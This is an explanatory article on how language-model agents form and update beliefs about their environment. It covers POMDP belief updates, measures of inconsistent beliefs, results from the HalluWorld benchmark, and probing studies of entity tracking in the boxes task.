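# How language-model agents keep track of the world: contradictory observations, stale beliefs and inconsistent memory

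## World state, observation and belief in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) connected to an environment it can act in, such as a text game, a simulated house, a file system or an online shop. The model writes a command, other software executes it, and the model receives the result as text. An agent rarely sees its whole environment at once, so it has to act on an estimate of the environment's state, which can be wrong.

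Suppose an agent in a text game opens the door between the kitchen and the garden, goes down to the cellar for a lamp, and comes back up several turns later. The kitchen description now mentions a stove and a table but not the door, so the agent can't tell from it whether it can type "go north" to reach the garden or has to open the door first.

The *world state* is what is actually true in the game at a given moment, including the position of the door and the contents of rooms the agent has left. The *observation* is the text the agent receives on one turn. The *belief* is what the agent takes the world state to be. These three can easily differ. The door may have swung shut while the agent was in the cellar, the earlier message about it may have been wrong, or the agent may have read an accurate message and then acted as though it had not. Even an accurate observation leaves a lot out.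 Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextWorld* that a game may answer "taken" whether the player picked up a blue key or a red apple, so a player who later finds a locked blue chest has to remember which it was.

### The agent loop and its log

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop that many later agents use. At each turn the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and software appends both to a log called the interaction history. When the agent chooses its action at turn t, the log contains o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ, where each o is an observation and each a an action. The model takes the whole log as input and produces the next action.

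ReAct added a second kind of output, the *thought*, which is free text such as "I opened the garden door earlier, so I can walk straight through." A thought only adds text to the log, which the model reads when it chooses its next action. It doesn't change the environment or produce an observation.

Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with Google's PaLM-540B. The agent solved 71% of the tasks with thoughts and 45% without, using the best of six prompts in each case. In the transcripts, they saw the agent without thoughts lose track of the state of the environment. In one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink basin that did not contain one. The loop is still used, but the evidence that thoughts help by keeping the agent's picture of the world up to date is weak. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024)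 traces the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms disrupt it.

In the basic version of this loop, the agent carries only the log from one turn to the next. The model's weights do not change as it plays, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) notes that each new conversation starts the model in the same condition, with no memory of earlier prompts. So on turn 20, the model has to get the agent's beliefs about the door from the log. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes the history as the belief state, which is updated by appending the latest action and observation.

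As long as the log fits in the context window (the text a model can read at once), the agent has lost no evidence, but the model still has to draw conclusions from it. If line 3 of the log records that the door is open and line 40 that it is closed, both lines stay, and the model has to work out which one to rely on every time it reads the log. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of the ReAct type as inferring their beliefs latently while choosing an action, without ever writing them down.

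Kim and Hwang (2025) argue in *CoEx* that an estimate that exists only in the model's processing of the history is hard to correct in a controlled way, because there is no entry for the door that anyone could edit. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Agent-BRACE* that the log grows in proportion to the number of steps, which increases the computation each step needs and makes the few relevant lines harder to find among the many irrelevant ones.

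### What a correct belief would look like

To call a belief wrong, one needs an account of what the agent should have believed given what it had seen. The usual one comes from robotics and operations research, and it predates language models by decades. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard statement of it, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, whatever happened before. A POMDP has six components:

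- S, the set of possible world states. For the door these are "open" and "closed".
- A, the actions available to the agent.
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward for taking a given action in a given state.
- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive.
- O, the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′.

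The agent never sees the world state itself. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into two parts: a *state estimator*, which maintains a probability for every possible world state, and a *policy*, which chooses actions based on those probabilities. The full set of probabilities is the *belief state*. If the estimator computes it correctly, past observations and actions add no further information about the current state, so the agent could discard its log of them.

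The estimator computes the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the action a and the observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the predicted probability of each state, based on the old probabilities and how the world may have changed since. The factor in front of the sum multiplies this prediction by how likely the observation would be if that state were the true one. The division only makes the results add up to 1.

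Robotics courses use a door to teach the calculation. In the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, students work out by hand what a robot should believe about a door after pushing it and getting a camera reading of "open". With a few assumptions, the same calculation applies to the text-game door. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the door is open. At each step, an open door has a 10% chance of shutting by itself, and a closed door stays closed. The agent's sensor is right 80% of the time. It now reads "closed", and it reads "closed" again at the next step.

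| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prediction after one step | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Times the chance of reading "closed" (0.2 if open, 0.8 if closed) | 0.162 | 0.152 |
| Belief after the first reading | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Prediction after another step | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| Times the chance of reading "closed" | 0.093 | 0.429 |
| Belief after the second reading | 0.18 | 0.82 |

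After one contrary reading, the agent should be close to undecided, with "open" still very slightly ahead. It would be ignoring good evidence if it stayed at 90%, and overreacting to a sensor that is wrong one time in five if it announced that the door was closed. The second reading more or less settles whether the door is open. If that reading had been "open" instead, the probability that the door is open would have risen back to about 78%.

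The near-even split after the first reading combines three possible explanations. There is a 52% chance that the sensor erred, a 25% chance that the door was closed all along, and a 23% chance that it has only just shut. How the agent should treat its older records depends on which explanation is true, and deciding whether the world changed or a report was mistaken is a separate problem.

How much a sensible agent changes its belief depends on the reliability of its sensor and the time that has passed. If the sensor never errs, one reading of "closed" should lower the probability of "open" from 90% to zero. A reading from a sensor that is right only half the time should have no effect, and the probability should fall to 81% only because a step has passed. If the agent never looks at the door again, its confidence that the door is open should fall below 50% after six steps, even though nothing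 it has read contradicts the original belief.

An agent can also learn from failing to see something. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares, with its goal in the third. The robot can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other squares apart, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It starts equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, which lowers the probability of square 1 to 10% and leaves 45% each for squares 2 and 4. It moves east again, makes the same observation, and is now 74% likely to be in square 4, at the east end.

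The agent keeps all these probabilities because, if it kept only the most likely state, it would walk toward the garden door in the same way whether that state had a probability of 52% or 99%. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a lost robot, which may do best to ask for directions or read a map, but can recognise the value of doing so only if it has some measure of its own uncertainty. In a POMDP, looking at the door is an action like any other, and the policy chooses it when the information is worth more than the step it takes.

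Nobody runs this calculation exactly for a realistic text environment. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, and a list of all its states. Twenty doors that can each be open or shut have over a million joint configurations, and a language-model agent usually has no figures for how often doors shut or messages are misleading. Singh and colleagues add that it is unclear how to express a probability distribution over such a world in text. The POMDP is more useful as a standard for checking an agent's beliefs, because we can use it to work out which way a belief should have moved and, in small cases like the door, how far.

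### What "belief" means for a language model

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the sceptical argument that a language model only predicts sequences of words, and so does not really know anything. They answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success rather than for tracking the truth, but humans track it in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict, though this argument does not settle whether any given model does.

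Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether an internal representation counts as belief-like. It should be accurate, it should be coherent, it should work in a uniform way across different subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. They treat all four as matters of degree. The last test matters most for agents. A researcher might find a pattern inside the model that matches the state of the door perfectly, but if the pattern doesn't affect whether the agent types "open door", it does little to explain the agent's mistakes.

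Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a single hidden number, read as the model's degree of belief in a yes-or-no fact, is enough to predict how the model will answer many different questions that depend on that fact. The three domains were whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, which player is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each of 500 cases per domain, they gave each model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then estimated the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest.

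The predictions were good for highly capable models. They ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They were much worse for weaker models, which matters because many experiments on agents' beliefs use small models. Smolin and Wilder also found that asking a capable model for a probability is a fairly good way to measure the hidden number. In their cases, though, the model reads one file and answers, without acting or receiving a second observation. The results therefore don't show that a model with a stable belief about a patient will keep an accurate one about a house over fifty turns.

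It also matters whether a belief belongs to a model in general or to one running copy of it, with its particular context. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, branched the reasoning into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs they measured. Beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to a single running copy. The belief about the garden door can hardly belong to anything else, because the underlying model has only general expectations about doors and has not been playing this game.

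Researchers can study agents without settling whether language models have beliefs in the way people do. As a working definition, an agent's belief is what it takes to be true of the world state, as inferred from its answers, written notes, internal activations or actions. These sources can disagree, which is a weakness of the definition. For example, an agent may correctly answer that a door is open and then type "open door" on the next turn, perhaps because it has misjudged the state or because it is copying a habit from the examples in its prompt.

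### Where a belief can sit

The most obvious place to look for a belief is in the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how, at each layer of the network, the numbers for later words take in information from earlier ones, and the prediction of the next word depends only on the final numbers for the last word. If line 3 of the log is to affect what the agent does on turn 20, some trace of it has to reach those final numbers. Researchers look for such traces with probes, often small classifiers trained to read a fact off the activations, and have recovered the state of the board from a model playing Othello. Activations are the form of belief that directly drives the next word, but they are also the hardest to inspect or repair, which is why Singh and colleagues object to relying on them.

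A belief can also be *text in the context window*, such as a thought, a running summary or a list of open doors. People and other software can read and check it. Ordinary summaries lose the agent's uncertainty, because "The garden door is open" is the same sentence whether the agent is 52% or 99% sure. Several methods have the agent write out its beliefs in a more careful form, some with a label for how sure it is.

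The remaining place is an *external store*, a database or program outside the model. Kim and Hwang's agent keeps part of its picture of the world in ordinary code. The code records where the agent is, what it carries and where it has seen each object, and updates these entries from every action and its result. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a store that holds probabilities. When queried for an object's location, it returns a list of rooms ranked by likelihood. If the agent searches a room and does not find the object, the program rules that room out and scales up the probabilities of the others, which is the POMDP update for a sensor that makes no errors.

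A memory store can affect an agent's actions only if its contents return to the context window as text and the model then incorporates them into its activations. A correct entry for the garden door may have no effect because it was never retrieved, or because the model had it in context but relied on an older line of the log. In both cases, an observer sees the agent try to open a door that is already open, but better retrieval would fix only the first failure.

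### The test environments

Much of the research on these failures uses a few text environments in which the experimenter knows the true state at every step. *TALES* (2025) combines three of them, TextWorld, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with older text adventures written by people in one suite.

TextWorld (Côté et al., 2018) generates text games for which the experimenter sets the number of rooms and objects, the length of the task, and whether there are doors between rooms. The player sees only the current room and what it is carrying. The game stores its state as a list of logical facts, so opening a fridge replaces the fact "closed" with "open". By contrast, an agent's log keeps the old line along with the new one.

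*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs text games of this kind with a three-dimensional simulation of 120 household rooms. It has six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The agent first has to find the object, often by opening drawers and cabinets one after another, and a failed command returns only "Nothing happens". Research on language models mostly uses only the text games. The agent has a small set of short commands. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten, including go to, take, open, close and heat.

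*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a house and its surroundings, ten locations in all, where the agent carries out 30 kinds of elementary-school science task, from melting a substance to growing a plant. It also models heat, electricity, chemistry and living things, and some of these processes run whether or not the agent acts, so ice left on a counter melts and a plant without water dies.

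In their standard form, these environments are easier to track than the door in the table. Their messages may be incomplete but are not deliberately noisy, and *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* treats the starting places of objects as the only uncertainty in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In the original version of TextWorld, built by Côté and colleagues, every action has a fixed result, so a door stays as the agent left it. One clear message should therefore be enough to establish the state of the garden door, and if the agent still gets it wrong, the cause is not a sensor error or the wind. In ScienceWorld, changes in the world can sometimes explain an agent's error, since a belief about a block of ice may be correct when the agent forms it and false ten turns later.

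## What makes an agent's beliefs inconsistent, and how this is measured

Researchers use the word "inconsistent" for at least four faults. A belief can be false, lack support in what the agent has seen, or conflict with another belief, or the agent can ignore the belief when acting. If an agent types "open door" at a door that is already open, it has made a mistake, but we can't tell from the command alone which of these faults is responsible.

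| Fault | The door is really | The log supports | The agent believes | The agent types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | closed | open | open | go north |
| Unsupported belief | open | neither | open | go north |
| Conflicting beliefs | open | open | open in one note, closed in another | go north |
| Ignored belief | open | open | open | open door |

The agent opened the door itself and still believes it is open, but the door swung shut while the agent was in the cellar. The belief is false but fully justified. Better reasoning over the log could not have corrected it, because the agent needed to look at the door again.

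The agent with the unsupported belief has never seen the garden door and assumes it is open because such doors often are. The assumption happens to be right, so a test that checks only whether answers are correct would not detect the problem, although the same assumption may be wrong in another house. A belief is also unsupported if the agent is more confident in it than the evidence justifies. In the earlier calculation with an unreliable sensor, one reading of "closed" should have lowered the agent's confidence that the door was open from 90% to 52%. An agent that stayed at 90% would have an unsupported belief whether or not the door was open.

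Conflict is harder to separate from the other faults. If an agent records a door as open in one note and closed in another, one of the notes must be false, but evidence may support both. Suppose an agent in a hotel with a hundred doors has good evidence that each door, independently of the rest, is 95% likely to be shut, and it writes "shut" beside every one. It should also be more than 99% sure that at least one door is open. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true. If the agent instead records probabilities for a single door, say 70% for "open" and 50% for "closed", the door's actual state can't make either number false, but the evidence can support at most one of them.

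Such conflicts appear in models' written reasoning. In *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026) had models read short stories stating that some actions did not happen, such as Emma placing a book on a shelf, and then asked about the final state. In 21% of the failed reasoning traces, the model identified an action as not done and then wrote out a new state as though it had been. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they read the stories but did not act in them.

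In the last row of the table, the agent has a true and well-supported belief but doesn't use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe three real cases of this. They put gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a maze with a key and a locked door, and showed it the whole maze at every step. In each case, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the fault is.

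In the same experiment, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning to see which move it favoured, and asked it six questions about the current state. The favoured move changed from a good one to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those changes all six answers stayed correct. The answers came from only 46 decisions, but they suggest that many of this model's bad choices did not begin with a mistake about the maze.

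### Variation between runs

Abichandani and colleagues use "inconsistency" for something different from all four faults. They start two runs of an agent from the same history and compare the actions step by step. The difference d is 0 if the two actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Their measure, recursive semantic divergence, is the expected value of

d(a₀, a₀′) + γ d(a₁, a₁′) + γ² d(a₂, a₂′) + …

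where aₜ and aₜ′ are the actions of the two runs at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count for less. The true state of the environment appears nowhere in this formula. An agent that types "open door" at an open door in every run gets a perfect score.

Something similar happened when Abichandani and colleagues trained small Qwen models to lower their divergence. On one task, a 7-billion-parameter model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and its runs varied less because it failed more consistently.

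Variation between runs can also be harmless. An agent that is 52% sure a door is open might reasonably walk toward it in one run and stop to check it in another. In other cases, the runs differ because the agent's beliefs differ. When Smolin and Wilder branched the reasoning of Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written beforehand. Repeated runs are therefore a good way to find unstable beliefs, but researchers still have to compare those beliefs with the world to learn which are correct.

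### Asking the agent and reading its notes

The simplest way to find out what an agent believes is to ask it. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single probability stated by one of the best models predicted its other answers more than 90% as well as all the rest of its answers combined. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer predictor.

Researchers who ask a model for probabilities can also check whether they fit the evidence, if the correct probabilities can be calculated. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) does this for card games, in which Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models state how likely they think each hidden possibility is. It calculates the correct probabilities by assuming that the players use the game's equilibrium strategies. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct ones. Treating every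 possibility as equally likely would have given about 0.35, so the models used only a little of the available information.

*Instrumenting Failure* separately scores whether each action is the best one given the model's own stated belief. Where actions responded to the state of the game, they agreed with stated beliefs more often than chance for Qwen and Mistral, by 19 and 17 percentage points respectively. For OLMo, they agreed slightly less often than chance, so its stated beliefs were little help in predicting its actions.

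Another weakness of asking is that the question can prompt the model to work out something it had not considered when it acted. Okcu and colleagues asked their questions in separate passes through the model, so a correct answer shows that the model could work out that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so before moving. A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how sure the agent is.

The agent writes its notes as it works, so they avoid the problem of prompting. But they can leave out a belief that the agent acts on, and they can lag behind its choices. Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning and forced it to choose a move, to find out when it had settled on one. In 753 decisions, the reasoning text at some point named the chosen move. In nearly all of these, the model had already settled on that move, typically 523 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of a word).

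A false note can evidently change what an agent does, even if true notes don't fully record its reasons. When researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move every time its confidence in its first choice had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when that confidence had been at least 95%.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

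If an agent types "open door", it presumably believes the door is closed, but this inference depends on an assumption about what the agent wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. An animal usually wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can often infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two could explain the same action.

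Telling the model what to aim for helps, though less with weak models. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for the two possible errors, and as a bet. Weaker models often had to be more confident in a fact to act on it when the decision was a bet, so judging their confidence from the bets alone would have underestimated it. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

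Okcu and colleagues tried to measure directly how far actions depart from beliefs. They trained probes to estimate the model's belief from its activations, and used its past moves to estimate how much it valued each position in the maze. The *belief-action gap* for a move a is

R = maxₐ′ E[g(s after a′)] − E[g(s after a)]

Here g is the estimated value of a position, and E averages over the possible current states, weighted by the estimated belief. The formula subtracts the expected value of the chosen move from that of the best available move. A gap of zero means that no available move was better according to the agent's estimated belief and values, even if the belief was false.

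The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the probes' accuracy on whether the door was open also fell, from 100% to 88.6%. So reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values without improving its picture of the maze.

The size of the gap is less certain because the estimated values predicted the model's moves poorly. They were right 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some moves that seem to ignore the model's beliefs may only look that way because the estimated values misrepresent what the model was trying to do. The probes may also have found information that the model doesn't use.

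### Scoring claims against a known world

A simulator offers a firmer standard, since it stores the true state and a program can compare each of the agent's claims with it. To do this, the researcher has to decide what counts as true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, set out the decision in three parts:

- The *reference world* is whatever determines the truth, such as a game's stored state, a database or a source document. It includes the possible states, the history of what has happened and the rules that connect them.
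- The *view function* determines which part of that world the model can see.
- The *conflict policy* determines which source prevails when two disagree.

Together these assign each claim a value of true, false or unknown. A model *hallucinates* if at least one claim in its output is false.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the conflict policy, the rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. This reply is a hallucination if the passage is the authority, but correct if the real world is.

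Liu and colleagues also separate false beliefs from other errors. In one example, an agent is told to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent says it is clicking "Submit", it is hallucinating. If it reads the page correctly but presses the wrong button, they call that a planning error. They also set aside cases where a model is unsure but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence.

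The definition therefore covers the first of the four faults and leaves out most of the rest. Stating the justified belief about the door that swung shut counts as a hallucination, because the claim is false in the reference world. A lucky guess about a door the agent has never seen is true, so it isn't counted. If two notes conflict, the score includes the false one but not the conflict itself, and an ignored belief doesn't affect the score if everything the agent states is true. To judge whether the agent reasoned well, a researcher has to check separately what it could see through the view function.

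### HalluWorld

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built a benchmark on this definition and published it in May 2026. It has three settings.

The grid setting has 839 questions on 33 levels, which contain doors, keys, coloured objects, floods, fires, rivers that carry things away and plates that open gates. The reference world is the simulator's state. When a written sign disagrees with what the model has observed, the conflict policy is to go with the observation. The chess setting has 350 questions, 50 for each of seven types, and a chess program determines the answers. The terminal setting has 529 questions about logs of an agent working on a Linux computer. Its reference world is the state of the file system and running programs, but the model sees only the log.

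The questions fall into five categories. *Perceptual* questions are about the current observation, *memory* questions are about information the model must track across several observations, and *causal* questions are about the effect of an action or process. *Uncertainty* questions test whether the model recognises what it can't determine, and *compound* questions combine several of these. The percentages below are error rates in the grid setting.

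| Model | Overall | Causal | Memory | Perceptual | Compound | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (with thinking) | 5.0 | 25.3 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 30.9 | 39.0 | 34.9 | 28.7 | 5.1 |

The stronger models read a scene almost perfectly and remember most of what they have seen. They are much worse at working out how the world changes, and have improved only modestly on GPT-4o-mini at this. Models with similar overall results can also make different errors. On a level where water advances one row per step, Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors about which tiles would still be passable, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43% of the time. The results only cover models up to the first half of 2026, so later models may do better.

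### Do models believe the notice board?

Several grid levels contain signs or notice boards, some of them false or out of date. Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently rely on written text more than on direct observation. On one level, a signpost has three false statements about a room that the model can see, and even strong models partly followed it. On another, a board lists where objects were before a river began to carry them along, and models used the list instead of working out the new positions.

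Their third piece of evidence is weaker. On a level about gates that stay open once triggered, Claude Opus 4.6 erred on 42.0% of questions when an accurate board explained the rule and on 28.4% when there was no board. Believing an accurate board can't cause errors, so excessive trust doesn't explain this result. Perhaps the text distracted the model from what it would otherwise have worked out.

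Models also differed in how the accurate board affected them. Of the 15 model configurations that Liu and colleagues tested on this level, five made more errors with the accurate board, eight made fewer and two made the same number. The error rate fell from 18.8% to 13.7% for o3 and from 28.7% to 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Nine of the 15 made fewer errors on a level with the same layout and an inaccurate board than on this level with the accurate one, although the two levels may have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

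The chess results give a cleaner comparison. Liu and colleagues showed the models a correct board and, in one condition, added a line of standard chess notation with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%, while some weaker models did slightly better with the false line. Written text can clearly override what a model sees, but it doesn't do so consistently.

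### The terminal logs

The terminal questions are closest to the work of real agents. In one log, an agent removes a setting called "alpha" from a training script and runs the script again, but the results file still lists the old value. A model that relied on the results file would believe the setting still applied. Of the 529 questions, 187 target stale memory such as this, in which a model relies on an outdated value instead of the most recent output.

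Liu and colleagues report the scores by category, so there is no separate figure for those 187. On memory questions, GPT-5.5 erred 2.8% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking 10.2% and GPT-4o-mini 57.4%. Overall, they erred 5.9%, 15.7% and 51.8% of the time. The difference between models with and without thinking is partly an artefact, because Liu and colleagues allowed models with thinking 16,384 tokens and those without it only 256.

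These figures don't estimate how often an agent loses track in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues chose a weak agent, GPT-4o-mini, to produce the logs because they expected its failures to make them longer and messier. GPT-5.4 then wrote and rated the questions, and Liu and colleagues kept only those rated fully answerable and hard. The models tested were also reading another agent's log and hadn't chosen any of the commands in it.

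Uncertainty questions were the hardest, with error rates of 23.1% for GPT-5.5 and 39.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. When the log isn't enough to answer a question, a definite answer is unsupported but may not be false, so this category also measures unsupported answers, which fall outside the benchmark's own definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe these errors as failures to answer "cannot determine". But in both of their worked examples, the right answer is that the log contradicts the claim, so the category appears to mix two skills, recognizing when the log isn't enough to answer and recognizing when it contradicts a claim.

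### Format and thinking effort

The same world can be easier or harder to track depending on how the software describes it. GPT-4o-mini erred on 18.8% of questions when the grid levels came as a list of objects and on 39.5% when they came as a map drawn in text characters. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.8% and 5.1%. The two formats share most of their levels, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A third format, which includes earlier observations, produced far more errors, with GPT-5.5 erring on 21.3% of questions. But all the causal levels used this format, and they would probably have been hard in any format.

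More thinking helped greatly in chess. In one type of question, the model can't see the board and must count captures over a sequence of 25 to 88 moves. GPT-5.5 got 85.4% of these wrong without thinking and none wrong with it. In the terminal setting, even a low thinking budget cut its errors on memory questions from 15.7% to 0.9%. The effect on uncertainty questions was uneven, with GPT-5.5 getting 19.2% wrong without thinking, 23.1% with a medium budget and 15.7% with a high one.

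On the causal grid questions, thinking made the Claude models worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 19.7% with no thinking to 27.1% with the largest thinking budget, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, but they did not test this explanation.

They also compared answers given during a dialogue, in which moves and observations accumulate as they would for an agent, with answers about the same states shown without the dialogue. Five of 12 models made significantly fewer errors in the dialogue, and none made significantly more. Errors became more frequent toward the end of a run in both conditions. GPT-5.5's error rate fell the most, from 40.7% without the dialogue to 27.4% with it, but even the lower figure is more than five times its error rate on the main grid test.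 A single HalluWorld percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions the model answered and at what point in the run.

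## How a language model works out the current state from text

*Entity tracking* is the ability to work out the current properties or location of each thing a text mentions after a series of changes. A model reading a log in which a door opens, closes and opens again could update a record of the door's state at each relevant line, or it could work out the state only when it is needed. Both methods can give the right answer, so researchers can't tell from error rates alone which one a model uses. To find out, they have looked at what models compute while reading.

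### The boxes task

Much of this research uses a test that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, the model reads what is in each of seven boxes, then reads between one and twelve operations that change the contents, and has to say what the boxes contain at the end. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes an object out, and *move* transfers an object from one box to another. Here is a short version with three boxes:

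> The key is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the …

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | key | lamp | cup |
| After the put | key | lamp, coin | cup |
| After the remove | key | lamp, coin | empty |
| After the move | empty | lamp, coin, key | empty |

The answer is the lamp, the coin and the key. Someone keeping a running record would fill in this table row by row and could then answer a question about any box. Someone working on demand would wait for the question, then look back through the text for mentions of Box 1, without working out what happened to Box 2.

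Scores on this task depend heavily on the prompt. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* When one operation had changed the box it was asked about, the model gave the box's exact contents 29% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt and 91% with two. With two examples, accuracy fell to 57% when seven operations had changed the box.

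A low score can therefore reflect the test's form as much as the model's ability. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) makes this argument using naturalistic stories instead of boxes. It reports that models with under a billion parameters can track entities in such stories, and that large enough models do so more accurately than people.

### Looking for a running record

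Tang and colleagues mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, an older model, and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B. They recorded the model's activations at the final "the", just before it had to name an object, and used them to train linear probes, a very simple kind of probe.

One set of probes tested whether the model represented the whole world. For each of 100 possible objects, a *global* probe predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, or that none did. Another set tested whether the model represented a single box. For each object, a *local* probe predicted only whether it was in that box. If the model had kept a running record of everything, both sets should have been accurate.

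For objects that the text mentioned, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time and the local probes nearly 90%. Guessing would score about 12% and 50% respectively, which explains part of the gap, but the global probes still recovered little. Probes that tested only whether the text had mentioned an object did well. The model evidently had information about which objects were in the story, but the global probes could not reliably identify which box each object was in.

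The 90% figure also makes probes look better than they are, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box and every correct "no" counts toward the score. The local probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were there.

Tang and colleagues used probes at the box number in each operation to test whether the model instead updates its record of a box at the point where the text changes the box's contents. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct. In the 70B model, the figures were 51% and 15%.

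Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant phrases in parallel once they know which box the question is about. If the models instead applied the changes to Box 1 one at a time after reading the question, early layers would represent only the lamp, later ones the lamp and the coin, and the last ones all three objects. Probes for the earlier contents should then work best in the earlier layers. On questions that the models answered correctly, these probes worked best at about the same layers as probes for the final contents. They were also less accurate, as one would expect if they were only picking up the overlap between the old and final contents.

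### How the model adds and removes an object

To see how the model gathers this information, Tang and colleagues traced which *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word position to another, affected the answer. In a put operation, some heads connect the box number in the question to an earlier mention of the same number. Others use that connection to find the object named there and raise its score as a candidate for the next word. The model handles "put the coin into Box 1" in much the same way as "the lamp is in Box 1", though partly with different heads.

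This lookup does not explain removal, since finding "cup" next to "Box 2" would make the model more likely to name the cup. Tang and colleagues therefore compared objects' scores with and without a remove sentence. The sentence raised most objects' scores, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. The removed object also fell when the question was about a different box than the remove sentence named.

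Probes could detect an object's removal at two positions, the object's name and the box number. Tang and colleagues tested which one the model used by erasing the information at one position at a time and having the model answer again. The model went back to listing the removed object when they erased the information at the object's name, but not when they erased it at the box number.

The model therefore seems to handle a removal by tagging the object, which makes the model less likely to name it as the contents of any box. In the original test, each kind of object is in only one box, so treating "removed from Box 2" as "gone from the world" never causes a mistake, and ordinary scores on that test could not have revealed the problem.

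### Three failures that the tag predicts

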